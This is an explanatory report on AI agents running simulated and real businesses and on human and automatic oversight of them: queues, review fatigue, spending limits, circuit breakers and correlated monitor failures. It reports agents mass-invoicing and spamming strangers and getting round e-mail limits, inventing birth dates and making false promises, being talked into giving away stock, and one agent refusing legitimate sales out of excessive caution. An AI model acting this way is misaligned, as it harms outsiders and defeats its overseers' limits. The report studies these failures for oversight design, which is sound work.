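Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* simulates a simpler business. The agent starts with $500 and runs one vending machine in San Francisco for a year. It finds suppliers online, negotiates by e-mail, restocks the machine and sets prices. Some suppliers try to cheat it, deliveries can arrive late and customers may demand refunds. The table shows average balances over five runs, as of late September 2026.

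| Manager | Balance after a year | Share of the estimate for a strong human strategy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | 17% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 15% |
| Grok 4.6 | $9,047 | 14% |

Andon Labs estimates the human score at about $63,000 a year, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. No one actually achieved that score. A person who played the original version of the game in 2025 finished with $844, less than the best model at the time. That was a single attempt, so it doesn't show what a good shopkeeper could do with practice.

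The top score has been rising by about $822 a month. If that continued, agents would take almost five years to reach $63,000. But progress has been uneven, and GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 equals more than five months of growth at that rate.

Success in one simulation doesn't guarantee success in another. Fable 5 had the best result in CEO-Bench but averaged only about $5,700 in Vending-Bench 2, which would put it outside the top ten. One reason may be that the two tests reward different skills. Chen and colleagues point out that a language model plays the suppliers in Vending-Bench, so an agent may get a good deal by making promises that a real supplier wouldn't believe. Customers in CEO-Bench follow formulas, so an agent can't persuade them.

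### From office fridge to high street

In the first phase of Project Vend, a 2025 experiment by Anthropic and Andon Labs, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with real customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Anthropic wrote that it would not hire the agent.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described that December, newer Claude models ran shops in San Francisco, New York and London, with better tools for finding suppliers and tracking costs and customers. Weeks with a loss became rare, which makes this the most encouraging of the real-money trials. Staff still had to restock the shops and help the agents out of trouble with customers, so the trial did not test a firm without people.

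Other shops have had mixed results. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) is mainly about Andon Market, a shop run by Andon Labs. A reporter from the local news site SFGate visited in September 2026 and found no customers and nothing useful for sale, and the shop was losing money fast. The article also reports that another machine Andon Labs helped set up went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters persuaded the agent to give away all its stock.

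PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) is more positive about a café in Stockholm, where an agent called Mona had a lease, a budget and full authority over operations. However, the report describes the café two weeks after the handover. A new café with an unusual manager may attract curious customers for a while, and a busy café can still lose money.

### Start-ups with real bank accounts

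Bottleneck Labs, a company that tests AI agents, gave them businesses to run online. The company's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business* describes the first test, in which the model took over an iPhone app with 61 users for 24 hours, with instructions to grow the business as much as possible. It gained five users and no new revenue, and spent $99.50 of its $350. Bottleneck Labs put the total loss at $447, which presumably includes the cost of running the model.

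Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports a larger test, in which seven models each received $300, a computer and a bank account and were told to make as much money as they could. After 72 hours, they had spent about $360 of their capital, attracted 11 genuine visitors and earned nothing, apart from $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost another $2,800, or $400 per business, so each business would have needed substantial sales just to cover the cost of running its model.

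The newest and best-documented of these trials is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, or MMM-Bench, which Andon Labs published on 5 December 2026. Three models each invented and ran five businesses. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the set-up. Each business had $1,000, a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and e-mail, and its agent could start other agents to help. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours and easy refunds. Each business also had to offer something that customers couldn't get by asking a chatbot.

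All 15 businesses lost money.

| Model | Average loss | Smallest and largest loss | Sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $89 | $18 and $254 | 0 | $0 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $203 | $95 and $503 | 11 | $698 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | $256 | $130 and $311 | 1 | $128 |

The ranking rewards inactivity. Astra came first without selling anything, and an agent that spent nothing would have beaten it. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), Astra calculated that doing nothing would be the most profitable strategy, though it relied more on pessimism than on data. Given the results of the other ten businesses, its pessimism was justified for a 77-hour contest. Most human founders would also have lost money by then, because a new business has to pay for advertising and mistakes before it has regular customers. The figures also leave out the cost of running the models, so the true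 losses were larger.

It is also unclear how independent the businesses were. Faisal writes that the rules allowed no human help, but also that Astra asked for it 21 times and that Neon completed tasks the other models passed to a person.

### Failures of control

Control theory would predict some of the agents' failures, such as those caused by delay. In the original Vending-Bench, described in a 2025 paper, agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in long, irrelevant exchanges from which they rarely recovered. An agent that wrongly believes its stock has arrived will send someone to fill the machine from an empty storeroom, then try to explain why the stock is missing.

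The agent running the iPhone app reacted too quickly for the information it had. In the last 12 hours it changed the price six times, starting with a discount to $4.99 a year and ending by making the app free. With about 60 users and an average of two hours per price, it couldn't have learned whether any of the prices worked. Other agents in Bottleneck Labs' trials hardly reacted at all. Almost all of the seven agents were idle for most of their 72 hours because they had told their software to wait. The model Muse waited for more than 40 hours without a break.

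It is unclear how much limited memory contributes to agents' failures. In Project Vend's first phase, a customer pointed out that a discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were almost all of the customers. The agent announced that it would end the discount, then brought it back within days. But the original Vending-Bench paper found no clear link between an agent's failures and the point at which its memory filled up. Good notes also seem to matter more than a complete record, since Fable 5 earned $12.6 million in CEO-Bench, which erases each agent's history every week except for a file of notes.

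Poor measurement did more damage. Project Vend's first agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and in the second phase Anthropic gave the agents records of what each item had cost. The agent with the iPhone app lost three hours when its web browser used up the computer's memory and froze the machine, and nothing in its records suggests that it noticed. It also spoiled its measurements by hiring 50 testers to raise the number of users and encouraging them to buy the app. If all 50 had signed up, the user count would have nearly doubled without showing whether anybody wanted the product.

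Better software can fix most of these problems. A program can record purchase costs, restart a frozen browser or prevent another price change until 100 people have seen the current price. A person could have noticed the problems, but so could another program that checked the right things.

### Failures of business skill

Many of the businesses would have failed even with perfect measurements, because the agents couldn't find enough customers or charged too little. In Project Vend's first phase, a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online. The agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind.

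In MMM-Bench, all 12 sales came through Google's advertising. Fable 5.2's funeral-programme business took $338 from two customers but lost $503, so it spent about $420 for each sale of $169. Fable 5.2's business preparing reports on energy rules for builders came closer to breaking even on each sale, spending about $113 for each $79 it took.

Of the people who clicked on Fable 5.2's advertisements, 1.7% bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its five businesses would have taken in about $1,640 instead of $698. They had spent about $1,710, so they would still have lost roughly $70 in total, even if the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil. To break even, Fable 5.2 needed both more convincing websites and cheaper advertising or higher prices.

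Some of the agents' difficulties came from their surroundings. The agent with the iPhone app could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt because those sites block automated visitors. Its bank's card-issuing system was faulty, and account errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. A human founder would have got past most of these obstacles in minutes. This is a reason to have a person available to assist the agent, but not to supervise it.

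An experienced manager could also give the agent business advice. That would help as long as the manager knows more about selling than the agent does, but agents are improving. In Vending-Bench 2, the best models find good suppliers, negotiate persistently and keep working at the same rate all year.

### Misconduct and excessive caution

The most serious failures harmed people outside the business. In Bottleneck Labs' larger test, Qwen 3.8 offered paid reviews of computer code. When its e-mail providers began blocking its messages, it found that the payment company Stripe would e-mail invoices on its behalf. It then sent 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers who had not ordered anything. In its reasoning, it considered whether this was too aggressive and decided it was "a legitimate sales action".

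Grok 4.5 collected about 780 e-mail addresses of job seekers from an online forum and advertised a CV-rewriting service to them. One job seeker complained publicly of receiving about three messages a day. When Grok reached its e-mail limit, it also began sending invoices, which totaled $81. Together the seven agents sent 2,797 e-mails.

Both agents treated the e-mail limit as an obstacle to get around. The limit applied to only one way of sending messages, but the harm came from contacting strangers by any means. MMM-Bench's rule prohibited unsolicited messages, whatever the channel. That rule may have helped, but how much is unclear because the trials also used different models.

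The models in MMM-Bench behaved very differently from one another. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on forms and promised customers things it didn't yet have. Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date. Astra was so cautious that it would not accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it read the 24-hour delivery rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. A supervisor would have to restrain Neon and encourage Astra, so the same instructions would not suit both. (Price-fixing by vending agents is another kind of misconduct, but one that can increase the firm's profit.)

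During Bottleneck Labs' test, the staff stopped Qwen's run when recipients began to complain, cancelled every invoice and later stopped Grok. This supervision was useful, but it relied on the victims to report the harm. Cancelling the invoices reversed most of the possible financial damage, but nobody could take back the e-mails. A person who approved each new kind of sales message before its first use would have had only a few decisions to make in 72 hours, and could have prevented both the financial damage and the e-mails.

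### With and without a supervisor

None of these trials directly tests the claim that machine-run firms need human supervision. A direct test would have the same agent run the same business with and without a human supervisor, because a business that fails without a supervisor might have failed with one too. No such trial of a whole business appears to exist.

The closest evidence comes from a single task, ordering stock. The classroom experiment in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* compared students, AI agents and teams of the two, and the teams earned more on average than either students or agents alone. This is evidence that people can add something, but the students were helping to make ordinary decisions rather than watching for failures. The task also gave the agents few opportunities for misconduct such as sending false invoices.

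In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic added an AI "chief executive" to manage the AI shopkeeper. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and it gave more refunds and store credit. Anthropic judged it to be little help. A strict procedure that required the shopkeeper to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price worked better. The chief executive's record supports the argument that a machine supervisor may share the weaknesses of the machine it supervises. It does not show that a person would have done better, since Anthropic did not run a version with a human chief executive.

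CEO-Bench could provide a proper test of supervision at a modest cost. Suppose an agent goes bankrupt in a third of its runs without supervision and in a tenth with a good supervisor. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 48 runs with a supervisor and 48 without. Fable 5's best run cost $265 in computing, so 96 runs would cost about $25,000. If the supervisors spent ten minutes on each simulated week, they would need about 570 hours in total.

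The design could also separate the three claims about supervision. Some runs could have a person who approves every major decision, some a person who reviews the company every simulated quarter, and others a second AI model that does the same work. A fourth group could have a fixed spending limit and no supervisor. Because CEO-Bench can repeat the same chance events, each group could face the same markets. The researchers should use many different markets, though, because testing in only one may just show which supervisor suits that market.

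## People as supervisors of fast automated systems

Engineers can judge a human supervisor as they would any other part of a control loop, by speed, capacity and error rate. A manager who needs five minutes to check an order has a capacity of 12 orders an hour, and one who overlooks a tenth of the bad orders has an error rate of 10%. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) adopts four conditions for effective supervision. The supervisor needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, self-control (which exhaustion can take away) and the motivation to do the job well. Knight Capital's technicians had the power to intervene, but their failed repair shows they lacked the knowledge.

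### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In 1983 the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper about chemical plants and aircraft. She wrote that designers automate a job because they think people are unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they couldn't work out how to automate, so the operator gets the hardest cases.

Automation also takes away the practice that would prepare operators for those cases. Someone who has run a plant by hand for years knows how it responds, but becomes slow and hesitant after years of watching a screen. In the coffee shop, the software might order stock without trouble for three years, until the supplier goes bankrupt. The manager, who has not placed an order in that time, then has to find a new supplier within days.

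Bainbridge's third point was that people can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens, so an automatic alarm has to monitor the system. But then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a firm uses a computer because it decides faster or better than people, they can't check each decision as it is made and can judge only whether the results look acceptable.

The crash of Air France flight 447 in June 2009 fits her description closely. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. French investigators found that the crew had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. One pilot pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled and hit the water about four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off. All 228 people on board died.

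Bainbridge suggested that operators should run the system by hand for part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She added that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. It is still unclear how quickly people lose skills when they supervise AI agents. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) lists declining skills among the reasons human checks on programming agents weaken, and calls for longer studies of how reviewers' abilities change.

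### Attention, trust and the time to take over

The classic experiment on attention dates from the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines. The psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps for two hours and report each time it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each later half-hour, so most of the decline in their performance happened within the first hour.

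Helpful software can make people less observant. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task with several gauges to monitor. Half of them had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid noticed the event 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, about two thirds of the students followed the recommendation.

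Taking back control also takes time. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton tested 26 drivers in a simulator where the car drove itself at motorway speed and then asked the driver to take over. There was no emergency, and the drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds. These times cover only the takeover itself. A firm's supervisor must also find out what has gone wrong, and Amazon's engineers needed 50 minutes to trace their 2025 outage to the missing addresses.

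### The review queue

A supervisor's capacity is limited too, and delays become long well before it runs out. Suppose λ cases arrive per hour on average, and a reviewer can clear μ per hour. If W is the average time from a case's arrival to the decision, then the number of cases waiting or under review averages λW. A new case must wait for all of these to finish and then for its own review. Each takes 1/μ hours on average, so W = (λW + 1)/μ, which gives

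W = 1/(μ − λ)

The table shows the result for a reviewer who clears 12 cases an hour.

| Cases arriving per hour | Average delay | Average delay if every review takes exactly 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 9 | 20 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
| 11 | 1 hour | 32.5 minutes |
| 11.9 | 10 hours | 5 hours |

The formula assumes one reviewer, cases that arrive independently at random, and review times that follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few very long ones. It also assumes that the queue has had time to settle. At 11.9 cases an hour, that takes months of continuous work, so a reviewer who starts each day with no backlog would have only about ten cases waiting after eight hours. But delays are longer when cases arrive in bursts, as they do when one fault causes many others.

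Delay matters most when faults spread. In the earlier example of a slow cascade, where failures took ten minutes on average to spread, a supervisor had to stop more than one in six to keep it under control. If these failures join the reviewer's queue, the reviewer gets to half of them in time when six cases arrive per hour, but to only one in seven when 11 arrive. The cascade gets out of control once the reviewer is busy more than 90% of the time, so a firm that keeps its reviewers fully occupied to save on wages weakens this safeguard. Two reviewers sharing a single queue can handle 22 cases an hour with an average delay of 31 minutes, about half the delay if each had a separate queue of 11 an hour.

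A reviewer with a long queue is likely to read faster. If 11.9 cases arrive each hour, cutting each review from 5 minutes to 2.5 reduces the average delay from ten hours to five minutes. A manager who measures only the delay will see an improvement, even if the reviewer has stopped noticing mistakes. Faas and colleagues gave four groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that an AI had graded, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with approaches such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for mistakes there.

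### Reviewing only some of the cases

A firm can also send fewer cases to the reviewer. If the reviewer checks a random tenth, nine out of ten isolated mistakes get through. A mistake that occurs in 30 cases has a 96% chance of appearing in the sample at least once, but by then the firm may have made it 30 times.

Escalation, in which software picks out the suspicious cases, is more efficient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for a filter that could do this. The filter is a language model that blocks risky actions by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It stopped 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. (With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%.)

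Suppose a firm uses such a filter to choose which actions a person reviews, and ten of its agents' 10,000 actions are harmful. The filter would send the reviewer about 48 actions, eight of them harmful. Reviewing these would take four hours, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000. The reviewer would never see the other two harmful actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up some work hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

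### How people supervise AI agents at work

Most of the field data come from programmers, who were the first to use AI agents on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. This figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve those too. By contrast, users reject 39% of the agent's plans. They may pay more attention to plans than to single commands, or plans may give them more to disagree with.

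To test whether people notice danger, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do programming tasks with the agent. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, similar to the decline in Mackworth's experiment. A supervisor who caught 13.6% of failures couldn't stop the cascade described above, even by reacting instantly.

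The testers had less reason to be careful than people at work, because nothing of their own was at risk. Anthropic published the result while replacing manual approval with an automatic check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. The catch rate in a firm could well be higher, but it would have to be several times higher before the firm could rely on manual approval.

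People without a software background did better in a different test, though not well. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people to supervise an agent during a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task. The participants who had to approve every action let through 40% of these. Some were fairly innocent, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% approved. Without that call, the figure falls to 32%. About a third of the participants let the agent permanently delete an old timesheet or read private messages. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

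Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting things. This group blocked less overreach than the people who decided on each action individually, mainly because they chose "ask" for 81% of their rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some of the group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison is less reliable than a fully randomised one. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision, so an owner who wants protection from limits set in advance has to set some rules to "never".

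People who carefully check an automated system's output may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use programming agents. They found that 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as connecting to outside services or running destructive commands. The share was almost as high, at 61%, among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. An agent's actions can do damage that never appears in the code, yet only 20% of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

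Knowing about the dangers of agents didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of at least one security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. People who take more risks may also hear about more problems, so the gap doesn't show that warnings make people careless. But it gives little support to the idea that a training course can fix inattentive supervision. Workload is a more likely cause. Half of the developers said both that agents had reduced their workload and that at least five of ten supervision tasks were very demanding, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with the agents.

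The error rate also varies with the circumstances. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. They found that people's scrutiny depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the possible consequences and the time available. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may just be tired. A system that learned from those approvals would ask for approval less and less often, even if the person had given them only out of tiredness.

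Users tend to supervise an AI agent differently as they gain experience with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it work without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by about the 750th session. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every step to watching and stepping in, though they may instead be interrupting more because they give the agent harder tasks, which go wrong more often. The data don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent harm.

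### What people can add

The same records contain good evidence for human supervisors. People most often interrupted Claude Code to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The developers in Wu and colleagues' survey most often stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). Only 34% gave a risky command as a reason. So people seem to contribute more by knowing what the work is for than by spotting a dangerous step in a long series of harmless ones.

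People can also use information that the software lacks, like the shop manager who looks out of the window. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, uses this point to explain why owners leave decisions to managers. An owner could write a rule to buy raw materials at the lowest price, but a manager may have heard that the cheapest supplier is in trouble with its workers or regulators. Fagan expects managers' discretion to lose value as more decisions become computable, but notes that no corporation today has eliminated that discretion.

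People can also respond well to unfamiliar emergencies. In January 2009, five months before the Air France crash, birds disabled both engines of US Airways flight 1549 shortly after take-off from New York. The checklist for losing both engines assumed that the aircraft was at cruising height, where the crew would have much more time. The captain started the auxiliary generator well before the checklist called for it, which kept the flight computers fully powered. He then judged that the aircraft couldn't reach a runway and landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the collision. All 155 people on board survived. When the crew took over, their instruments were working and they could understand the situation, whereas the Air France crew had conflicting speed readings.

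Another advantage of human supervisors is their authority. If the coffee shop can't pay a bill on time, its manager can ring the supplier, explain why and promise payment by Friday. An AI agent can send the same message, but the supplier may doubt that anyone will stand behind it. A person in the right role can also close a branch, settle a dispute or decide that the firm will stop selling a product. Owners could grant an agent some of these powers, so the advantage depends partly on custom and law rather than on human ability.

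Most of these contributions take minutes, hours or days. They suit a supervisor who has time to think, keeps in practice and sees a small number of difficult cases. A person who approves hundreds of routine actions a day would struggle to make any of them.

### What the law requires

A law can require a human supervisor even where a machine would do the job better, or leave supervision optional where an engineer would want it. The main example of such a requirement is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people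 with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight in proportion to a system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Manheim and Homewood criticise the Act for assuming without evidence that human oversight works, and for leaving standards bodies to define effective oversight.

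The duty has not yet taken effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed it. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, most obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems now apply from 2 December 2027. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems built into products. Telukunta and colleagues still gave August 2026 as the starting date in a paper they dated 12 August.

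Many decisions in a machine-run firm will fall outside Article 14 even then. According to the National Law Review, the stand-alone systems it covers include those used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Software that ranks job applicants for the coffee shop would normally count as high-risk, but software that orders the coffee wouldn't. The Act's categories are based on the harm a system could do to people's safety and rights, so they give no protection against a fault that ruins the firm without threatening either.

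Company law requires people for a different reason, because someone must be answerable for the company. In Britain every company must have at least one director who is a natural person, meaning a human being. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, every director of a corporation must be a natural person. Germany has the same rule for the managing directors of its limited companies. An AI model can't fill these positions.

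None of these rules requires directors to approve daily decisions. Under Delaware's statute, a corporation's business is managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so the board can delegate extensively. Since the *Caremark* case in 1996, Delaware courts have also expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious legal problems to them. In control theory terms, this is a duty to maintain a supervising loop. Even that may be demanding, as research cited by Manheim and Homewood found that boards can't fully control, monitor and oversee a company all at once.

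Firms may be able to avoid the requirement by using other legal forms. The American law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it by contract to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. Other lawyers doubt that courts would accept this. A rule is also hard to enforce when nobody can find the owner. Fagan describes an automated newsletter that collects articles, sends them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter could keep running.

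## Automatic limits and machine monitors in place of people

A newsletter with no known owner has nobody to supervise it, so only its own software, or that of its bank and e-mail provider, can keep its spending and mailings within limits. Firms with attentive owners also depend on automatic safeguards. Most of these are far simpler than an AI model, and they fail in different ways.

### Limits and circuit breakers

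A spending limit adds up what an agent has paid and blocks any payment that would push the total over a set amount. A rate limit caps the number of actions in a given period, such as e-mails per hour. A spending limit combined with a slower review also caps the possible loss. If the coffee shop's software can spend at most $500 a day and the owner checks the accounts every Sunday, a fault can cost at most $3,500 in payments before the owner sees it. A lower limit would reduce this figure, but one too low for the shop's busiest day would also block good orders.

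Alex Goryachev describes a developer who set up four agents to research, analyse, verify and summarise a task. Two of them passed the same exchange back and forth for eleven days because nothing capped the number of steps or the cost. This is only an anecdote from a blog, but a cap of 100 steps would have ended the exchange without anyone watching.

Limits fail when they measure the wrong thing. A cap on each order doesn't stop an agent from placing ten smaller orders, and a cap on payments doesn't stop it from selling coffee at one cent a tin. Limits can also fail when two agents check the same balance at the same moment, because each may find enough money for its own payment when there isn't enough for both. A limit may also not be connected to the program it should restrain, as at Knight Capital.

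A circuit breaker stops an activity when a measurement looks abnormal. In software, it usually counts failed requests to another program. After five failures in a row, for example, it blocks requests for 30 seconds, then lets one through as a test and returns to normal if that one succeeds. The pause gives an overloaded program time to recover.

Stock exchanges use circuit breakers that respond to prices. The pause in the 2010 flash crash lasted five seconds, while American exchanges generally stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day. A badly chosen threshold can do harm. In January 2016 China introduced a breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The thresholds were so close that investors had a reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the market shut. The breaker closed the market on two of its first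 four days before the authorities suspended it.

Breakers also produce false alarms. Suppose a breaker stops orders for a product when its daily sales are more than three standard deviations from their average. If sales follow the normal distribution, the breaker will trip by chance about once a year. A shop with 1,000 products would have almost three false alarms a day, and each time a person or another program would have to decide when to resume orders.

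### Isolation and staged release

Isolation limits damage without having to detect it. If a firm splits $10,000 equally among separate bank accounts for five agents, one faulty agent can lose at most $2,000. But the separation has to be real. PocketOS's agent was working on a test version when it deleted the live database. Buffers such as spare stock don't need a sensor either, but they can hide a fault. With a month's coffee in the back room, the shop may not notice for weeks that its orders have stopped.

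In a staged release, a firm gives a new version of its software a small share of the work, compares the results with those of the old version, and restores the old version if the new one does worse. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 orders a day and the new version spoils one in 1,000. If the new version handles 1% of the orders, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing within a day and a 95% chance within three. Over three days, the new version would spoil about three orders, compared with about 300 if it handled all of them. This test would miss a fault that appears only in the year-end accounts.

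Going back to the old version doesn't always undo the damage. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers without a staged release. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but about 8.5 million computers had already crashed. Many couldn't stay running long enough to receive the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

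In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for systems whose best controller is too complex to verify. The complex controller normally runs the system, while a simple controller with well-understood behaviour serves as a backup. A third program monitors the system and switches to the simple controller while the system can still recover. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose advanced flight software has a backup based on the control rules of the older 747.

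Suppose the coffee shop must always keep $2,000 in the bank for wages. An AI agent can spend up to $1,000 a day, and the simple controller only reorders the usual 20 tins, which sales easily pay for. A program checks the balance once a day. If it leaves the agent in charge, the balance can fall by $1,000 before the next check, and orders the agent has already placed can cost up to another $3,000 after the simple controller takes over. The program must therefore switch to the simple controller whenever the balance is below $2,000 + $1,000 + $3,000 = $6,000.

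The arrangement fails if the agent's outstanding orders exceed $3,000, if the bank balance is wrong, or if both controllers depend on the same faulty till. Engineers can calculate fairly well when an aircraft can still recover. A similar calculation may be possible for a firm's cash, but hardly for its reputation. The fixed rule in CEO-Bench is some evidence that a simple controller could run a business for a while, though the researchers had tuned the rule to that market.

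Du and Chan recommend using an AI model as the slow supervisor and passing every adjustment it makes through a safety filter before it takes effect. In the shop, the filter might reject any stock target outside 50 to 200 tins, which would limit the effect of the model's mistakes on the ordering software.

A firm can also reduce an agent's powers gradually. Telukunta and colleagues propose an "error budget" for decisions, which reduces an agent's autonomy as its mistakes use up the budget. For example, an agent with a budget of ten bad refunds a month might need approval for large refunds after the eighth. This works only if the firm can reliably identify bad refunds.

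Safeguards that rarely act can break without anyone noticing, so Telukunta and colleagues also recommend drills in which the firm causes faults on purpose. Suppose an automatic payment stop breaks once every ten years on average. It will be broken about 5% of the time if the firm tests it once a year, and about 0.4% of the time if the firm tests it monthly.

### When two checkers share a weakness

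Companies can't use a spending limit to judge whether a supplier is honest or a reply to a customer is accurate. Some use a second AI model for this. Elena Kvochko, the head of Trustguard AI, calls this "LLM as a judge" and compares it to how a newsroom works (Fortune, 2026).

How much a second checker adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults and their mistakes are independent, both miss the same fault 0.01% of the time. Safety engineers allow for shared weaknesses with a beta factor, which ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* defines as the share of a component's failure rate that comes from common causes. With a beta factor of 10%, common causes make both checkers miss 0.1 × 1% = 0.1% of faults. Each checker also misses 0.9% of faults independently, so both miss another 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.008% by coincidence. Together they miss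 about 0.11% of faults, 11 times as many as if all their mistakes were independent.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Faults per million that two checkers miss | Faults per million that three checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| 1% | 198 | 101 |
| 10% | 1,081 | 1,001 |
| 50% | 5,025 | 5,000 |

One checker alone would miss 10,000 faults per million. If two checkers share 10% of their misses (a beta factor of 10%), adding a third with the same weakness hardly reduces the number of faults that get past them all. Cutting the shared portion to 1% would instead remove four fifths of the faults that two checkers miss.

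### The Knight–Leveson experiment

In the 1980s some engineers hoped to make software reliable by having separate teams write versions of the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. The method depends on different teams making different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

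In one experiment, 27 students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students received the same specification and could not discuss the work with each other. Every program had to pass 200 tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests.

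According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), two or more programs would have failed in the same test about 127 times if the failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two tests eight programs failed together. About half of the faults involved more than one program. For instance, some students forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. Knight and Leveson blamed such faults on the difficulty of the problem rather than on the specification, which they had corrected after an earlier experiment.

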